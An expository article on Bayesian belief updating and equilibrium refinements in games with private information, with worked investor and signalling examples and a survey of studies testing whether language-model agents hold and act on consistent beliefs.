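# Bayesian belief updating in games with private information, and whether language-model agents approximate it

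## Games in which players do not know each other's payoffs

In a game of incomplete information, some players do not fully know the game they are playing, usually because they do not know what the others want. A union bargaining over wages does not know how much the firm could afford to pay, and bidders at an auction do not know what the painting is worth to the other bidders. Players can still learn something from each other's actions, because what people do depends on what they want. A firm that settles on the first day, for example, could probably have paid more. The standard account of how a rational player would draw such inferences and act on them combines Bayes' rule for revising probabilities with the idea of an equilibrium between strategies. Economists have used it since the late 1960s to study auctions, bargaining and reputation. More recently, researchers have put language models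 into the same kinds of games to test whether they behave roughly as a rational player would.

### Harsanyi's lottery

Until the 1960s, game theory dealt almost entirely with players who knew the rules and one another's payoffs. The economist John Harsanyi thought this was a serious defect, and that nobody had fixed it because analysing games without this knowledge seemed to require an endless sequence of expectations. Suppose two firms compete on price and neither knows the other's costs. Firm 1's best price depends on what it expects firm 2's costs to be. But firm 2's price depends on what it expects firm 1's costs to be, so firm 1 needs an expectation about that expectation, then another about firm 2's expectation of that, and so on. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (Harsanyi, 1967) proposed a way to analyse the game without writing down the whole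 sequence.

Harsanyi modeled private information as a lottery. Before anyone moves, chance (called "nature" in game theory) draws a *type* for each player from a probability distribution that all the players know. This distribution is the *prior*, and it gives the probabilities of the possible types before anyone has observed anything. Each player then sees only its own type, which contains all of its private information. For two competing firms, a type includes costs, financial reserves, and what the firm has learned about its rival, so two firms with identical costs but different information count as different types. This is how a type can include beliefs about other players' beliefs. Each firm knows the whole structure of the game but not which type its rival drew, and it can handle that uncertainty with existing tools from probability theory.

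The lottery can be hypothetical. Harsanyi also offered a more natural interpretation, in which each player is drawn at random from a population of possible players, such as firms that differ in their costs or in how well informed they are. Experimenters often run a real lottery, assigning each participant a type at random.

The device requires the players' beliefs to fit together, as if everyone had started from one shared distribution and then taken account of their own type. Harsanyi (1968), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by `Bayesian' Players, Part III*, called games "consistent" if such a distribution exists and "inconsistent" otherwise, and showed that in the consistent case it is essentially unique. The basic model therefore excludes two firms whose views of their industry could not have come from a shared distribution. The condition also matters for experiments, because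 a player who starts with a different prior will draw different conclusions from the same evidence even if they update correctly.

### An investor and a guarantee

An investor is deciding whether to put money into a venture with a partner who is either reliable or opportunistic. The partner is the *counterpart*, the player whose type the investor does not know. The investor's prior probability that the partner is reliable is 1/4. Investing pays 4 if the partner is reliable and −2 if the partner is opportunistic, and staying out pays 0.

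If the partner is reliable with probability p, the expected payoff from investing is 4p − 2(1 − p), or 6p − 2, which is above zero only when p exceeds 1/3. A *best response* is an action with the highest expected payoff given a player's beliefs. At the prior of 1/4, investing has an expected payoff of −0.5, so the best response is to stay out.

Now the partner offers a guarantee. Suppose that reliable partners do this 80% of the time and opportunists 20% of the time. These two numbers are *likelihoods*: the probability of the observed move if the player who made it has a given type. What the investor wants is the probability the other way round, of the type given the move. That is the *posterior*, and Bayes' rule supplies it:

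P(reliable | guarantee) = P(guarantee | reliable) × P(reliable) / P(guarantee)

The denominator is the overall chance of seeing a guarantee, which is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.35. The posterior is therefore 0.20 / 0.35, or about 0.57. Of 100 partners, 25 are reliable, and 20 of those offer a guarantee. The other 75 are opportunists, and 15 of those offer one. So 20 of the 35 partners who offer guarantees are reliable. At a posterior of 0.57, investing is worth about 1.43, so the investor should invest.

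The same rule is often easier to use with odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds that the partner is reliable are 1 to 3. A reliable partner is four times as likely as an opportunist to offer a guarantee, so the posterior odds after a guarantee are 4 to 3, which is the same probability of 0.57. The threshold of 1/3 corresponds to odds of 1 to 2, so any move that reliable partners make more than one and a half times as often as opportunists is enough to change the investor's decision. A move that both types make equally often leaves the odds unchanged, even if it looks trustworthy.

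The absence of a guarantee is also evidence. If none arrives, the likelihood ratio is 0.2 to 0.8, the odds of reliability fall to 1 to 12, and the probability falls to about 0.08. Weighted by how often each case occurs, the two posteriors, 0.57 and 0.08, average to the prior of 0.25. No Bayesian can expect, before seeing the evidence, that it will on average move their belief in a particular direction. The evidence is still useful, because an investor who can wait to see whether a guarantee comes will invest 35% of the time and earn 0.5 per venture on average, while one who must decide without that information does not invest and earns nothing.

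The investor can also make the right choice with an inaccurate belief. After the guarantee, someone who puts the probability at 0.4 or 0.95 makes the same choice as someone who correctly computes 0.57. Before the guarantee, estimating 0.35 instead of 0.25 is enough to cause a bad investment. Good choices are therefore weak evidence of accurate beliefs, so experimenters interested in both need to measure beliefs separately from choices.

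The reasoning so far assumes that the 80% and the 20% are fixed facts about partners. But an opportunist who knows that guarantees attract money has a reason to offer more of them, and the likelihoods then depend on the opportunist's strategy.

### Equilibrium when every type has a plan

Once both sides are choosing, each player needs to predict what the others will do. In a game with types, a strategy is a plan that specifies an action for every type the player might have. The plan includes types the player does not actually have because the other players cannot see which type came up, so their own choices depend on the whole plan.

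A *Bayesian Nash equilibrium* is a plan for every type of every player such that each type's plan is a best response to the others' plans. In symbols, a player i with type tᵢ chooses the action a that maximises

Σ P(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) × uᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ), t)

Here t₋ᵢ stands for the others' types, s₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ) for the actions their plans specify for those types, t for everybody's types, and uᵢ for player i's payoff. The sum is over all the types the others might have. Harsanyi (1968), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players Part II*, showed that any ordinary Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own) of the game with the lottery gives an equilibrium of this kind for the original game.

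Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives an example in which an entrant, strong with probability 0.6 and otherwise weak, decides whether to enter a market. The incumbent decides whether to fight or accommodate without knowing the entrant's type. A strong entrant earns 1 if the incumbent fights and 3 if it accommodates, a weak entrant earns −2 or 2, and either type earns 0 by staying out. The strong type therefore always enters, while the weak type enters only if it expects accommodation. The incumbent gets −1 from fighting a strong entrant, 2 from fighting a weak one, and 1 from accommodating either. If both types enter, the incumbent's expected payoff is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 2 = 0.2 from fighting and 1 from accommodating. So the incumbent accommodates, both types enter, and neither player would gain by changing plans.

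The weak entrant does well here only because strong entrants are common. If the probability of strength falls below 1/3 and the payoffs stay the same, an incumbent that expects both types to enter would rather fight. A weak entrant that foresees this would stay out. But if only strong entrants enter, the incumbent prefers to accommodate, and a weak entrant would then want to enter after all. The game therefore has no equilibrium without randomisation.

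### Hidden payoffs and hidden cards

Harsanyi distinguished incomplete information from imperfect information. Information is incomplete when players do not know the rules of the game, which include the payoffs. It is imperfect when they know the rules but have not seen some earlier move by another player or by chance. Poker is a game of imperfect information because players know the hand rankings and the size of the pot but not each other's hands.

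The lottery turns a game with unknown payoffs into a game with a hidden draw. An unknown motive can then be treated mathematically in the same way as an unknown card, because each is the result of a draw that one player saw and another did not. Poker can therefore test the skill the investor needs.

Kuhn poker, a standard simplified poker game, has three cards: jack, queen and king. Two players put in one chip each and receive one card each, and the first may then bet one more chip. Suppose you are the second player, you hold the queen, and the first player bets. The prior odds that the first player holds the king rather than the jack are 1 to 1. In every equilibrium where the first player bluffs, they bet a king three times as often as a jack, so the posterior odds are 3 to 1 and the probability that you are beaten is 0.75. If you call, you win 2 chips a quarter of the time and lose 2 otherwise,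 for an average of −1, the same as folding. This bluffing rate therefore makes you indifferent between calling and folding, which you must be in an equilibrium where you sometimes do each.

These games suit experiments because a computer can work out the right answer at every decision. For this reason, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) used five card, dice and board games to test three small open models in *Instrumenting Failure*. They measured the models against a *reference posterior*, which the experimenter computes from a specified prior and a specified model of the counterpart's play. Their model of play closely approximates equilibrium. The reference is exact when the opponent plays that way, but it is only a benchmark against their other opponents, one of which always bets. The investor's 0.57 is also a reference posterior, and an investor who assumed different guarantee rates would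 get a different number even if they applied Bayes' rule correctly.

Poker leaves out part of the problem. The deck fixes both the list of possibilities and their prior probabilities, but a negotiator starts with neither and must first think of what the other person might want. A model that updates well over three cards has shown only that it can update its beliefs when the possibilities and priors are given.

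Language-model researchers also use "incomplete information" more loosely than Harsanyi did. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) apply it to repeated games in which both players see the full table of payoffs and the only unknown is the opponent's fixed habit of play. They note the difference, and some of their other experiments are closer to Harsanyi's sense because the candidate opponents have different payoffs.

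### What a language model's belief might be

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. It becomes a *language-model agent* when someone gives it the rules and history of an interaction as text and treats its output as a choice of action. In one of the games that Sobotka and colleagues used, the prompt contains the points for each combination of actions A and B, the history of the rounds so far, and a request for a single letter. Kingston and colleagues count the prompts and the program that reads the answer as part of the agent. This is sensible because a change in either can change how the agent plays.

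A language model does not have to compute a posterior in this setup. Harsanyi's theory assumes that players have beliefs, but researchers have to look for evidence of a language model's beliefs, and they have done so in three places.

The easiest way to measure a player's beliefs is to ask. A *stated belief* is the set of probabilities that a model or a person reports on request. Kingston and colleagues ask for it in a separate call that includes the same game state but omits the action the model has just chosen, so that the model cannot tailor its answer to its move. They acknowledge that this also makes a mismatch between stated belief and action hard to interpret, because the model may have ignored its belief when it acted, or it may have acted on a different belief that it never stated.

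An *internal belief* is an estimate of a hidden quantity, such as the opponent's card, that a researcher can decode from the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes the text. Researchers usually do this with a linear probe, a simple statistical model trained to predict the hidden quantity from those numbers. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information in usable form, but not that the network uses it to choose an action. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) also raise the concern that the probe must be trained on the right answers, so the researcher may have introduced some of the information it decodes.

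Finally, one can infer a model's belief from its choices alone, without relying on its statements or internals. An *implied belief* is the belief that would make an agent's observed choices a best response. Harsanyi had already defined a player's subjective probabilities by the player's choices. If the investor invests, we learn only that p is at least 1/3, but we can narrow the range by repeating the offer with larger possible losses. The threshold is 5/9, or about 0.56, for a loss of 5, and 0.6 for a loss of 6. An investor who accepts the offer with a possible loss of 5 but refuses the one with a possible loss of 6 therefore has an implied belief between 0.56 and 0.6.

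Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, on decision problems with no other player. They varied the threshold in nine steps and looked for the point where the model switched its choice. The method works only if the model switches once, because no single belief can account for choices that go back and forth. GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning effort switched once in every case. Qwen 3.6, a smaller open model that ran without reasoning, did so in fewer than half of the harder problems.

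The belief implied by a choice also depends on what we assume the agent wants. An investor who refuses a good bet may think the partner is dishonest, or may hate losing money. Yamin and colleagues therefore developed two conditions that a stated probability must meet to count as the belief behind a choice, neither of which requires assumptions about the agent's preferences. First, the choices must shift systematically as the stated probability shifts. Second, once we know the stated probability, the choice should not help us guess the truth any better; if it does, the agent had information that it left out of its report.

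An ideal Bayesian who reports honestly has identical stated, internal and implied beliefs, but a language model's can differ. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which gpt-oss-20b, a small open model navigating a simple maze, correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then walked into the wall. This is an example of the *belief-action gap*, in which an agent does not choose a best response to its own stated or internal belief.

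*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tests whether a model's stated probabilities and its decisions reflect a single underlying belief. Smolin and Wilder gave each model 16 different requests about the same case, some for probabilities and some for decisions, and checked whether a single hidden number, inferred from some of the answers, could predict the rest. The prediction worked well for the most capable models in all three settings, one of which was Werewolf, a party game of secret roles. It worked much less well for weaker models, some of which contradict themselves, for instance by giving an event a 60% chance and then turning down a bet on it at 2 to 1. Smolin and Wilder found that some of these models are better described as having one underlying estimate than as having no settled belief, because they convert that estimate into probabilities and into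 bets on scales that do not match.

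## Learning a player's type from its moves

A coin lands heads at the same rate however people bet on it, so anyone who knows the rates for a fair and a biased coin can use Bayes' rule to estimate from a run of tosses how likely it is that the coin is biased. The investor treated partners the same way, assuming fixed rates at which they offer guarantees: 80% for reliable partners and 20% for opportunists.

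Now the partners choose whether to offer a guarantee. Either type gains 3 if the investor invests. A guarantee costs a reliable partner 0.5 and an opportunist 1, perhaps because opportunists more often have to pay out on it. An investor who relies on the old percentages invests whenever a partner offers a guarantee. An opportunist then gets 2 by offering one and nothing otherwise, so all opportunists should offer one, and the 20% figure is wrong. Once every partner offers a guarantee, seeing one leaves the investor's belief at the prior of 1/4, so the investor doesn't invest. Guarantees then cost money without attracting investment, so partners stop offering them.

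The likelihood of a move depends on each type's strategy, which depends in turn on how the investor will interpret the move. An equilibrium therefore has to specify beliefs as well as strategies. Rasmusen (2005) explains in *Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information* that players update their beliefs assuming that the others are following their equilibrium strategies, which themselves depend on those beliefs.

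### Perfect Bayesian equilibrium

The partner and the investor are playing a *signalling game*: a sender who knows its own type makes a move, and a receiver who sees the move but not the type responds. A *perfect Bayesian equilibrium* of a signalling game consists of a strategy for each player and a belief for the receiver after every possible move, such that:

- each type of sender makes a move that is a best response to the receiver's strategy;
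- the receiver's response to every move is a best response to the receiver's belief after that move;
- after any move that has positive probability, that belief follows from Bayes' rule.

The last condition asks for the same calculation the investor made before, except that the likelihoods now come from the equilibrium strategies.

A Bayesian Nash equilibrium does not require best responses after moves that nobody makes, so it allows empty threats. Kreps and Sobel (1994) give an extreme example in *Signalling*, in which the receiver threatens to blow up the world if the sender sends a certain message. The sender never sends it, so the receiver never has to act, and neither gains by changing plans. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium excludes the threat because blowing up the world is not a best response to any belief about the sender.

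If no type makes a certain move, the denominator in Bayes' rule is zero, so the rule gives no answer. The receiver's belief after such a move is an *off-path belief*, and in a signalling game the definition allows it to be anything. In longer games, game theorists have not agreed on how beliefs at different points must fit together. Milchtaich (2026), in *Agnostic Sequential Rationality*, calls the general notion "somewhat nebulous".

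### Education as a signal

The classic signalling game comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973). An employer cannot tell how productive job applicants are but can see how much education they have. In Spence's numerical example, some workers have a productivity of 1 and others of 2, and employers pay what they expect a worker to produce. Education level y costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones only y/2. Education does not affect productivity.

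Suppose the employer believes that everyone with education of at least y* has a productivity of 2 and that everyone else has a productivity of 1. Workers then have reason to get either no education or exactly y*. A less productive worker nets 1 without education and 2 − y* with it, so he gets none if y* is above 1. A more productive worker nets 1 without education and 2 − y*/2 with it, so he gets y* if it is below 2. For any y* between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers get the education, and every new hire confirms the employer's belief.

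In a *separating* equilibrium like this one, each type makes a different move, so the move reveals the type. This works only because education costs the less productive workers more. If it cost everyone the same, both groups would make the same choice. In a *pooling* equilibrium, all types make the same move, so the receiver's belief stays at the prior. For instance, nobody gets an education and the employer pays everyone a wage equal to the average productivity. All other equilibria are *semi-separating*. In the simplest kind, one type always makes a certain move and another type sometimes makes it, so seeing that move changes the receiver's belief but leaves some uncertainty.

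Spence's example has infinitely many separating equilibria, one for each threshold, and off-path beliefs sustain the wasteful ones. If the threshold is 1.8, no applicant has an education of 1.2, so nothing corrects the employer's belief that such an applicant would be unproductive. Spence requires the employer's beliefs to be correct only for the signals the employer observes. The more productive workers therefore spend 0.9 on education, when barely more than 0.5 would have been enough to set them apart.

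### How many opportunists offer guarantees

The investor's game has no separating equilibrium at the costs given above. If only reliable partners offered guarantees, the investor would always invest after one, and opportunists would copy them and earn 2. If only opportunists offered guarantees, offering one would reveal the partner as an opportunist, so no opportunist would pay for it. Both types always offering a guarantee is not an equilibrium either, because the investor would keep its belief at 1/4 and refuse to invest.

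This leaves the semi-separating case, in which reliable partners always offer a guarantee and opportunists offer one with some probability q. An opportunist randomises only if both choices have the same expected payoff. An opportunist who offers no guarantee reveals their type and gets 0. One who offers a guarantee gets 3r − 1 on average, where r is the probability that the investor then invests. The investor must therefore invest after a guarantee with probability r = 1/3.

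The investor, too, randomises only when indifferent, which happens at a posterior of exactly 1/3. So q has to satisfy

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75q) = 1/3

which gives q = 2/3. Of 100 partners, all 25 reliable ones and 50 of the 75 opportunists offer a guarantee, so a third of the guarantees come from reliable partners. It remains to check that reliable partners want to offer one. They get 3 × 1/3 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is better than nothing.

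After a guarantee, the investor's posterior is therefore 1/3, compared with 0.57 under fixed habits. With fixed habits, waiting to see whether a guarantee came was worth 0.5 per venture to the investor. Here the investor earns nothing on average, because opportunists imitate reliable partners up to the point where acting on a guarantee no longer benefits the investor. Bluffing in Kuhn poker works the same way.

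Raising the cost of a guarantee to opportunists from 1 to 2 doesn't make it better evidence in this equilibrium, because q stays at 2/3 and the posterior stays at 1/3. The investor's behaviour does change, since r has to rise to 2/3 to keep opportunists indifferent. The posterior doesn't depend on the prior either. If only 10% of partners are reliable, opportunists offer guarantees 22% of the time and the posterior after a guarantee is again 1/3. An investor who has correctly understood the game will therefore seem to ignore the base rate.

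Real players may not arrive at these probabilities. In *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games*, Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler (2026) ran four standard learning algorithms on signalling games. In games with a single separating equilibrium, all four reliably reached it. In games whose only equilibrium was semi-separating, three failed to converge and the fourth converged only from some starting points.

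### An equilibrium with no guarantees

The investor's game has another equilibrium, in which neither type of partner offers a guarantee and the investor never invests. Without guarantees, the investor's belief stays at the prior of 1/4, so staying out is a best response. Partners have no reason to pay for a guarantee if the investor would stay out even after seeing one. Staying out after a guarantee is a best response if the investor believes that anyone who offered one would probably be an opportunist, and any off-path belief below 1/3 is enough.

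Kreps and Sobel describe a receiver like this as one who "threatens with beliefs". The investor can no longer threaten anything absurd but can still hold a suspicion that makes refusal reasonable. The suspicion need not be extreme. The equilibrium also survives if the investor assumes that a guarantee was a mistake, which both types are equally likely to make, and so keeps the belief at 1/4. Rasmusen calls such unchanged beliefs "passive conjectures".

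Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, proposed a stricter concept than perfect Bayesian equilibrium. If players could occasionally make any move by mistake, every move would have positive probability and Bayes' rule would always apply. In a *sequential equilibrium*, beliefs must be the limit of the beliefs computed this way as mistakes become rarer. This is a real restriction in games with many steps, because a single pattern of mistakes has to account for all the beliefs at once. Because the condition is hard to verify, *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2026) uses a weaker consistency condition that an algorithm can check.

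The stricter concept changes nothing in the investor's game. Suppose that reliable partners offer a guarantee by mistake with a tiny probability ε, and opportunists with probability kε. The posterior odds that a partner who offers one is reliable are then 1 to 3k, however small ε is. If k is 1, the investor's probability that the partner is reliable stays at 1/4. If k is 10, it falls to 0.03, and if k is 0.1, it rises to 0.77. The definition of sequential equilibrium doesn't fix k, so the off-path belief is no more restricted than before. The same holds for signalling games in general, because every perfect Bayesian equilibrium in these games is also sequential, as Zeng (2025) notes in *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games*.

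Milchtaich objects that theorists can choose off-path beliefs almost at will, even though strategies have to be justified as best responses. Such beliefs can't be defended as a convention that players have settled into either, because the situations they concern never arise. Milchtaich would accept a set of strategies only if it is a sequential equilibrium under every belief that some pattern of slips could produce. The no-guarantee equilibrium fails this test because an investor with a belief of 0.77 would invest. The semi-separating equilibrium passes because partners sometimes offer guarantees and sometimes don't, so Bayes' rule determines every belief. The test is so strict that some games have no equilibrium that passes it.

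### The intuitive criterion

Most economists have instead tried to say which off-path beliefs are reasonable. The best-known proposal is the *intuitive criterion* from *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (Cho and Kreps, 1987). It tests one equilibrium at a time, starting with a move that no type makes in that equilibrium. If a type could not gain from the move even if the receiver gave the response that type likes best, among those that are reasonable under some belief, the receiver should give that type probability zero after seeing the move. If some other type would then be sure to gain by making the move, the equilibrium fails.

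In the no-guarantee equilibrium, every partner gets 0. An opportunist who offered a guarantee and won the investor's trust would get 3 − 1 = 2, so opportunists could gain from offering one, as could reliable partners. The criterion therefore excludes neither type. The investor may still believe that a partner who offers a guarantee is an opportunist, so the equilibrium passes the criterion.

If the opportunist's cost of offering a guarantee rises to 3.5, an opportunist who offers one loses 0.5 even if the investor invests, and 3.5 otherwise. The investor should therefore conclude that anyone who offers a guarantee is reliable, and invest. A reliable partner can count on this reasoning and earn 2.5 by offering one, so the no-guarantee equilibrium fails. That leaves a separating equilibrium in which reliable partners offer guarantees, opportunists do not, and the investor trusts every guarantee.

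Wolitzky's lecture notes (2024, *Lecture 3*) present the criterion as an unspoken speech by the sender. If a guarantee costs 3.5, a reliable partner could say, "I would lose money on this guarantee if I were an opportunist, even if you trusted me, so you should believe that I'm not one." If it costs 1, the speech would be false. The criterion does not help distinguish types when messages are free, because any type can then send any message at no loss.

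In Rasmusen's example, a university cannot tell which applicants to its economics PhD would enjoy it. Only 10% of the population would, and the other 90% hate economics. In one equilibrium nobody applies, because the university would reject any applicant as a probable hater. But haters lose by applying whether or not they get in, so under the intuitive criterion any applicant must love economics, and the university should admit them. Bayes' rule allows this belief, but it also allows the others Rasmusen lists. An unexpected application could be a mistake, in which case the applicant is a hater with probability 0.9. Or perhaps only a hater would be foolish enough to apply where rejection is certain, which makes the probability 1.

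A stricter test, D1, does remove the no-guarantee equilibrium at the original costs. It compares how often the investor must invest for each type to benefit from offering a guarantee. An opportunist breaks even if the investor invests a third of the time, and a reliable partner breaks even at a sixth. Any response that would tempt an opportunist would therefore tempt a reliable partner even more, so D1 requires the investor to rule out an opportunist after seeing a guarantee. Banks and Sobel (1987), in *Equilibrium Selection in Signaling Games*, proposed a milder restriction called divinity. In this game, it requires only that a guarantee not make the investor more suspicious. A belief of 0.3 meets this requirement and still keeps the investor out, so the no-guarantee equilibrium survives.

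The choice of test can determine a theory's whole prediction. In one application in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (Li, 2026), a company borrows from an investor and may later refuse to repay, in which case a court gives the company's assets to the investor. Only the company knows how much those assets are worth. Li shows that in every equilibrium that passes the intuitive criterion, each company earns only what the company with the least valuable assets would earn if investors knew its type, even if such companies are very rare. Li regards the criterion as one of the weakest standard restrictions, yet it selects the worst outcome for every type of company.

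### Stiglitz's objection

The economist Joseph Stiglitz argued that the reasoning behind the intuitive criterion undermines itself. Zeng works through the objection using Spence's job market, with productivities of 1 and 2 as before. Suppose that only 10% of workers are less productive and that, in a pooling equilibrium, nobody gets an education and everyone earns the average productivity of 1.9.

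A less productive worker who chose an education of 0.15 could get at most 2 − 0.15 = 1.85, which is less than the 1.9 they get in the pooling equilibrium. A more productive worker could get 2 − 0.075 = 1.925, which is more than 1.9. According to the criterion, the employer should therefore take a worker with this education to be the more productive type and pay 2, so the pooling equilibrium fails.

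But if productive workers are going to get an education of 0.15, the employer should conclude that anyone without it is unproductive and pay them 1. The less productive workers would then get the education too, since 1.85 beats 1. With everyone educated, the employer goes back to paying the average of 1.9. Productive workers then get 1.825, less than the 1.9 they started with, so they had no reason to deviate. The criterion changes the employer's belief about educated workers but not its belief about uneducated ones, which makes the two beliefs inconsistent.

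The criterion's result is also hard to accept in this case. With two types of worker, the only outcome that passes is the least-cost separating one, in which productive workers end up with 1.5 and the others with 1. Both groups would be better off pooling, which would give each worker 1.9. Kreps and Sobel raise the same objection using the example of used cars. Owners of good cars have to offer large warranties to set themselves apart as long as there are any bad cars, even if only 1% of cars are bad.

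The objection does not apply to the investor's game when a guarantee costs 3.5. Once reliable partners start offering guarantees, the investor distrusts partners who don't, but an opportunist would still lose by offering one. The criterion fails when the excluded type would also want to switch once the other types had.

Zeng responds by comparing whole equilibria instead of adjusting one belief at a time. Roughly, one equilibrium is "more persuasive" than another if it contains a message that all its senders would want to send, either because they prefer that equilibrium or because they would no longer benefit from staying with the other once the rest had switched. In the two-type job market, this criterion selects pooling when at most half the workers are less productive, and separation otherwise. In the investor's game at the original costs, it favours the semi-separating equilibrium over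 the one without guarantees, because reliable partners get 0.5 instead of 0 and opportunists get 0 in both. The approach assumes that the receiver expects senders to play the equilibrium they like best. Zeng finds this natural because the sender moves first, but it is an assumption about how people coordinate and does not follow from Bayes' rule. In some games the comparisons are also circular, so no single equilibrium ranks first.

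Other replies change the game so that unexpected moves no longer need a special theory. Fudenberg and He (2017), in *Learning and Type Compatibility in Signaling Games*, derive off-path beliefs from inexperienced senders who try out moves to see what happens. Wolitzky also describes a model by Denti in which the receiver must pay a little to observe the sender's move. Receivers won't pay to watch for a move that never comes, so they cannot punish it. This removes some implausible equilibria, but the equilibrium without guarantees is still possible, because an investor who always stays out has no need to look.

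### Which posterior is correct

A posterior is correct only relative to a model of the other player's strategy. After seeing the same guarantee and starting from the same prior, an investor should conclude that the partner is reliable with probability 0.57 if partners have fixed habits, 1/3 if they play the semi-separating equilibrium, and 1 if a guarantee costs opportunists 3.5 and the types separate. If partners are playing the no-guarantee equilibrium, a guarantee has probability zero, so Bayes' rule does not give a posterior.

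An investor who is unsure of the strategy can include that uncertainty in the calculation. Suppose the investor assigns equal probability to the old habits and the semi-separating equilibrium. A reliable partner then gives a guarantee with probability 0.9, halfway between 0.8 and 1, and an opportunist does so with probability of about 0.43, halfway between 0.2 and 2/3. After a guarantee, the posterior probability that the partner is reliable is 0.41, and the investor should invest. But the investor now also needs a prior over strategies, which neither the payoffs nor the rules of the game provide.

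An experimenter has to tell participants how the partners choose, or ask them what they assumed, to separate arithmetic errors from different assumptions about strategy.

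## Beliefs about other players' beliefs

So far the partner has known the investor's prior. Suppose instead that some investors start at 1/4 and others, who have had better luck with partners, start at 1/2. An investor who starts at 1/2 will invest unless something arouses suspicion, so an opportunist who expects to meet one has less reason to pay for a guarantee. How much the investor can infer from a guarantee therefore depends on what opportunists believe about the investor's prior. The investor needs a belief about that belief, the opportunist needs a belief about the investor's belief, and so on without end. Harsanyi introduced types to avoid writing out this sequence.

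A player's *first-order* belief is about the facts of the game, such as whether the partner is reliable. A *second-order* belief is about the other player's first-order belief, and a third-order belief is about the other player's second-order belief. The infinite sequence of these beliefs is a *belief hierarchy*.

### How a type contains a whole hierarchy

Suppose the investor looks up the partner's record, which is good for 80% of reliable partners and 20% of opportunists. The partner knows that the investor has looked but not what the investor found. The game now has four types, two for each player. An investor who found a good record assigns probability 0.57 to the partner being reliable, and one who found a bad record assigns 0.08. A reliable partner assigns probability 0.8 to the investor having found a good record, and an opportunist assigns 0.2.

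These numbers determine every level of the hierarchy. An investor who found a good record has a first-order belief of 0.57. Their second-order belief is that, with probability 0.57, the partner assigns an 80% chance to the investor's belief being 0.57 and a 20% chance to it being 0.08, and that, with probability 0.43, the partner assigns a 20% chance to 0.57 and an 80% chance to 0.08. Third-order beliefs, which concern what each type of partner thinks about the second-order beliefs of each type of investor, follow from the same numbers.

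Harsanyi didn't prove that every hierarchy corresponds to some type. Mertens and Zamir (1985), in *Formulation of Bayesian Analysis for Games with Incomplete Information*, did. Let S be the set of games that n players might be playing. S has to be compact, a technical condition that every finite set meets. Then there is a set of types T such that

T = the set of all probability distributions on S × Tⁿ⁻¹

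In words, a type is a probability distribution over the possible games and the other players' types. Because T appears on both sides of the equation, Mertens and Zamir build T in stages. They start with S, add each player's possible beliefs about S, then each player's possible beliefs about all of that, and so on. Beliefs at different levels must agree with each other, and players must be certain of their own beliefs. Mertens and Zamir show that any beliefs that meet these conditions up to one level can be extended to the next, and T comes from the limit of this process.

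The resulting type space is *universal*, meaning that any other model of this kind without duplicate types fits inside it. The theorem justifies Harsanyi's shortcut because every coherent hierarchy can be represented as a type. Mertens and Zamir also showed that a model with finitely many states can approximate any model in the universal space as closely as one likes. Heifetz and Samet (1998), in *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs*, later proved that a universal space exists even without the topological conditions.

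### Do players share a prior?

The universal space also contains players whose beliefs could not have come from a common prior. In a small model, we can check for a common prior by multiplying odds. In the example above, the investor's odds of reliable to opportunist are 4/3 after a good record, and the odds of opportunist to reliable are 12 after a bad record. An opportunist's odds that the investor found a good record are 1/4, as are a reliable partner's odds that the investor found a bad one. The product of these four odds is 1, as it must be if all four beliefs come from one joint distribution. If opportunists thought the investor equally likely to have found either record, the product would be 4, and no common prior would fit.

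Harsanyi argued for assuming a common prior on the grounds that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for holding different probabilities. Any difference between two rational people's beliefs must then come from a difference in what they have learned. The assumption also constrains theorists, who could otherwise explain a war just by assuming that each side started with an optimistic prior about winning.

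Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists accept that two people with the same information can have different utilities, such as different tastes in food, but not that they can assign different probabilities. Savage's standard theory of rational choice derives both utilities and probabilities separately for each decision maker.

Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, questions whether the common prior assumption is meaningful. If a type only describes a player's current beliefs, there was no earlier stage at which players held priors, so it makes no sense to ask whether they shared one. If such a stage did occur, the model is meaningful, but Gul considers it un-Bayesian and still finds the common prior problematic.

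Bonanno and Nehring (1996) answer the first point by defining a common prior in terms of the players' current beliefs. Multiplying the odds does the same in a small case, since it uses only what each type believes now. Defining a common prior this way makes the assumption meaningful but gives players no reason to satisfy it. Harsanyi's argument concerned people who start with the same information, and on Gul's first reading the players had no such starting point. Hanson (2006) offers a different reason, based on where priors come from. If two people agree that whatever gave them different priors had nothing to do with which events are likely, neither has grounds for favouring their own. Hanson concludes that Bayesians who agree enough about where their priors came from must have the same priors.

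The common-prior assumption is also hard to refute by asking people what they believe. If the players agree about what is possible, any finite model has a counterpart with a common prior that matches its beliefs up to any chosen finite level. An experimenter who measures first- and second-order beliefs can therefore reject a common prior only by also fixing the list of types.

### Agreeing to disagree

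Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. Something is *common knowledge* between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. The result holds even if the two have quite different evidence and reveal none of it.

If it is common knowledge that Ann's posterior for an event is 0.7, then her posterior must be 0.7 in every situation that remains possible anywhere along the chain of "Ann knows that Bob knows that Ann knows". Her average posterior across these situations is therefore also 0.7, and that average equals the prior probability of the event given that one of these situations is the real one. If Bob's posterior is also common knowledge, the same argument applies to him with the same situations and the same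 prior, so his posterior is 0.7 too.

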